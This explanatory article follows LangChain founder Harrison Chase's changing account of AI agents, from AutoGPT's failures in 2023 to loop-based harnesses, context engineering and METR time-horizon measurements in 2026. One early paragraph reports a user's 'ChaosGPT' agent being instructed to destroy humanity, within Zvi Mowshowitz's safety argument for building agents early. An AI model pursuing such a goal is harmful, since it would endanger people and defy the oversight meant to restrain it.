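All of these numbers are now history. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best general-purpose agent answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public validation questions.

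### The same faults as a safety question

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and its risks, noticed many of the same faults in April 2023. AutoGPT got distracted, got stuck in loops and left tasks half finished, and he could find almost nothing it had accomplished. Like Chase, he expected the first useful agents to have narrower goals and methods.

Chase saw an engineering problem, but Mowshowitz was mainly interested in what would happen when someone solved it. He argued that people were going to turn language models into agents whatever anyone advised, and one user had already set up "ChaosGPT" with instructions to destroy humanity. If nobody built agents until the models were far more capable, dangerous ones could appear suddenly, so he thought it was good that people were building them while AutoGPT was harmless and there was time to learn from mistakes. He expected the next generation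 of models to make such agents much more robust and a lot scarier.

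## How did Chase's explanation change once such loops began to work?

In June 2024, Chase did not expect a plain loop like AutoGPT's to become the best way to build an agent. By January 2026, he was saying the loop had been the right idea from the start, but the models and the software around them had been too weak for it.

### The forecast of June 2024

Pat Grady, one of the interviewers from Sequoia Capital, asked Chase whether the custom designs of 2024 were a stopgap. Chase thought some were. He thought elaborate designs that offered only general-purpose planning and reflection would probably disappear once models were trained to do both.

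Planning specific to one business would stay outside the model. For example, a software engineer plans differently from a scientist, and scientists at different companies plan differently, according to Sequoia Capital's *“Goldilocks” Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, an essay based on the interview.

Chase also thought that if models became very good and reliable at planning, the best design would be a simple loop with all the developer's rules in the prompt. He didn't think models would get that far, for two reasons. The first was efficiency, because a programmer who knows that one step always follows another can just put them in that order. The second was reliability, because a business may need to be certain of the order, and a model's behaviour varies from run to run.

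### "We're finally there"

In *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, a January 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Chase said that running a model in a loop had always been the idea behind agents and that "AutoGPT was basically this". He said that neither the models nor the software around them had been good enough, but both had since improved and agents were starting to work, first in coding.

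Chase dated the turning point to around June or July 2025, when Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), Deep Research (which writes research reports) and Manus (a general-purpose agent) were taking off. LangChain noticed that all of them ran a model in a loop and differed from earlier attempts mainly in how they managed the information the model received. It then started building its own version, Deep Agents. Chase thought many programmers felt the change only at the end of the year, with Claude Opus 4.5, though he said the reason might just be that the winter break gave them time to try Claude Code.

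He gave VentureBeat much the same account in March 2026, saying that AutoGPT had the same architecture as that year's leading agents but its models couldn't run reliably in a loop. He added that the surrounding software had taken so long to improve because developers couldn't refine it while no model could run in it. So he blamed both the models and the software, but by his account the models had to improve first.

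In 2024 Chase criticized AutoGPT's design as too general and unconstrained, but he later praised the same loop for being "so simple and so general purpose". His opinion of the design had changed a lot, though the two views are compatible, since strict rules help a weak planner more than a strong one.

### What a harness adds

Chase calls the software around the model a harness. It gives the model planning tools, files and ways to manage its context. A framework, such as the original LangChain package, supplies interchangeable parts and leaves developers to arrange them. The makers of a harness have already made most of those choices.

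Much of this is context engineering, which Chase described to VentureBeat as giving the model the information it needs, when it needs it and in a form it can use. One technique is compaction, or shortening the history before it fills the context window. Windows have grown from at most 32,000 tokens for the original GPT-4 to 400,000 for GPT-5, according to Second Thoughts' *GPT-5*. But at 500 tokens per step, even the larger window fills after 800 steps, and one long document can use far more than 500 tokens.

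Deep Agents has an answer to several of the problems that troubled agents in 2023:

| Problem in 2023 | Feature of Deep Agents |
|---|---|
| The agent lost track of its objective | A planning tool, with which the model writes a to-do list and tracks its progress |
| The history outgrew the context window | Compaction, with the full messages saved to files |
| Long tool results filled the prompt | Files, from which the model reads what it needs |
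| Details of side tasks cluttered the context | Subagents, which work in separate contexts and return only a result |

The to-do list in Deep Agents resembles BabyAGI's, but the model can write and consult it as it works. BabyAGI's program used separate prompts to add and reorder tasks. Chase gave the example of an agent that is on the second, third or fourth step of a 200-step process and needs some way to keep track of its place.

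With files, the model can now look up old messages itself. In 2023, the program searched for old steps that seemed relevant and put them in the prompt. A developer can also store instructions for particular jobs as "skills", which the model reads only when it needs them. Chase told VentureBeat that the trend was to give models more control over what they see, whereas in November 2023 he had found that the most reliable agents left much of that control to the program.

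Harnesses also cause new mistakes. LangChain saw subagents do a lot of work and then end with a message like "Look at my work above". The main agent receives only that final message, so it had no access to the rest. LangChain responded by improving the prompts so that the main agent tells the subagent what its final answer must contain. BabyAGI had failed in a similar way when it asked a model to format a weather report without passing on the report.

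### How the forecast did

Chase was largely right about reflection. In 2026 he described coding agents that in effect judge their own earlier work, going back to correct it when they run into an error.

Chase correctly expected models to get better at planning, and he credited newer "reasoning" models with much of the improvement. He also expected elaborate but generic designs to fade away, but LangChain now makes one. Its Deep Agents still comes with a general-purpose planning tool, and Chase said that the prompts in some harnesses run to hundreds of lines.

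Of his views, his doubts about the loop proved the least accurate. By his own account, the most successful long-running agents of 2025 used it. But a loop with files, compaction and subagents is no longer very plain, and his two reasons for doubting it still apply to jobs with a fixed order, such as handling refunds.

Chase was right that developers would still have to supply business-specific planning, but less accurate about where they would put it. In 2024 he expected some of it to move into prompts and much of it to stay in custom designs. In 2026 he said it was moving out of the graph of permitted steps and into the tools and written instructions, which left the complexity the same but put more of it in ordinary language.

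### Why a better model can rescue the same loop

A small improvement at each step makes a large difference over a long task. The following calculation is an illustration, not Chase's argument. Suppose an agent must get 200 steps right in a row:

- With 99% success per step, it finishes 0.99^200 ≈ 13% of the time.
- With 99.9% success per step, it finishes 0.999^200 ≈ 82% of the time.

Both models run the same loop. On a five-step task they would succeed about 95% and 99.5% of the time, so a short demonstration would barely show the difference.

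The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but neither is true of real agents. A model that misunderstands the goal at the start will probably get many later steps wrong too. But newer models often correct their errors, as Second Thoughts noted. If the 99% model immediately fixed nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate would fall to 0.1% per step, and it would also finish 82% of the time.

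A change in training helps to explain why models improved at this. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new training stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding puzzles. Karpathy wrote that models trained this way learn to break problems into smaller ones and to go back and forth between approaches. These skills are close to the planning and reflection that Chase expected to see trained into models, and a model needs them when nobody has planned its steps in advance.

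### How long a task can models finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured the improvement. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work by itself.

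The first three estimates below come from METR (2026), and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version, March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

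METR originally put GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes, before revising its set of tasks. The intervals for the newest models are wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge them.

METR added longer tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is nearly 700 times GPT-4's figure.

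That ratio needs careful reading because equal multiples on this scale aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 started at the bottom of the easier range, but the later models still went far beyond that range.

These results support Chase's view that the models of 2023 were too weak, but they are less informative about harnesses. METR ran some models in a simple ReAct loop and others in fuller software such as Claude Code. When it changed its testing software and repeated the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Each changed by about a third, partly because of noise. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was more than thirty times GPT-4o's.

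This didn't test planning tools or subagents, so a good harness could still matter more than these figures suggest. Chase pointed to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark whose leaderboard lists the harness alongside the model. Scores there vary with the harness, and Claude Code was not at the top. He also said that models and harnesses are hard to separate, because AI companies now train their models on the same kinds of file and command-line tools that harnesses provide. He thought nobody could have known two years earlier that harnesses built around files would work best.

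### First drafts

Chase still didn't consider agents fully reliable in 2026. He told Sequoia that their best uses were long jobs that end in a first draft for someone to review. A coding agent proposes a change, and a programmer usually checks it before it goes live. Other agents search logs after a software failure and report to an engineer. At Klarna, when the first-line support bot fails, a longer-running agent writes a report on what happened for the human who takes over.

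Independent tests from later that year support this caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In June, METR (2026) could not find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the model still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritize. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

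Models seem to be weak at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, described a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. This fits the explanation based on training, since a program can check whether code runs much more easily than whether an evaluation is worth doing.

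As in 2023, Chase was also interested in agents that learn from experience. LangChain's Agent Builder, a product for making agents without code, lets an agent edit its own instructions when a user corrects it. Chase wanted to add a nightly process that would read the day's records and update the instructions, which resembles reflection in Smallville. He had seen how much memory mattered when he rebuilt his own email assistant in Agent Builder with the same starting prompt and tools but without its accumulated memories. He said it "kind of sucks now".

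Chase told VentureBeat that OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant that had gone viral, succeeded because its makers were willing to "let it rip" in ways that no major AI lab would. He questioned whether acquiring OpenClaw brought OpenAI any closer to a safe version for businesses. AutoGPT had also attracted people by running with few constraints, but it worked too poorly for the lack of constraints to matter much.

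### What LangChain had to sell

Each of Chase's explanations pointed to something LangChain offered. In 2023 he said developers couldn't see what went wrong inside their agents, and LangChain was working on LangSmith, which records every step. In 2024 he recommended custom designs, which developers could build with LangGraph. By 2026 his answer included a harness, and LangChain offered one called Deep Agents. Chase predicted that most companies would eventually use a harness "from us or from someone else" because building one is so hard.

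LangChain earns most of its revenue from LangSmith, its debugging product, while LangGraph and Deep Agents are open source. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*, reported in November that investors had valued the company at $3 billion. Sequoia, the venture capital firm that hosted the January interview, wasn't neutral either. Sonya Huang mentioned during the interview when it had "first got into business with" Chase.

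LangChain's own results need the most caution. In July 2026 it adjusted Deep Agents to suit NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model by changing prompts, tool descriptions and other software, without retraining the model. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA & LangChain launch open stack for AI agents*, relayed the companies' report that this produced the highest accuracy of any open model on LangChain's Deep Agents benchmark. But LangChain chose the changes after studying runs from that benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

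None of this makes the explanations wrong. A company may build a product because its founder already believes that developers need it, and people with nothing to sell saw the same failures in 2023. A Tom's Hardware reviewer who tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI couldn't find one practical use that either handled well. The advice to inspect each step also makes sense because, as Chase pointed out, a developer can't tell from the code what will be in the model's context at step 14, when the previous 13 steps could have added almost anything.

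Chase's main explanation in 2026 was also not especially flattering to LangChain. He gave much of the credit to better models, which other companies make. When Huang asked whose harnesses he admired, he named Claude Code, Factory and Amp.
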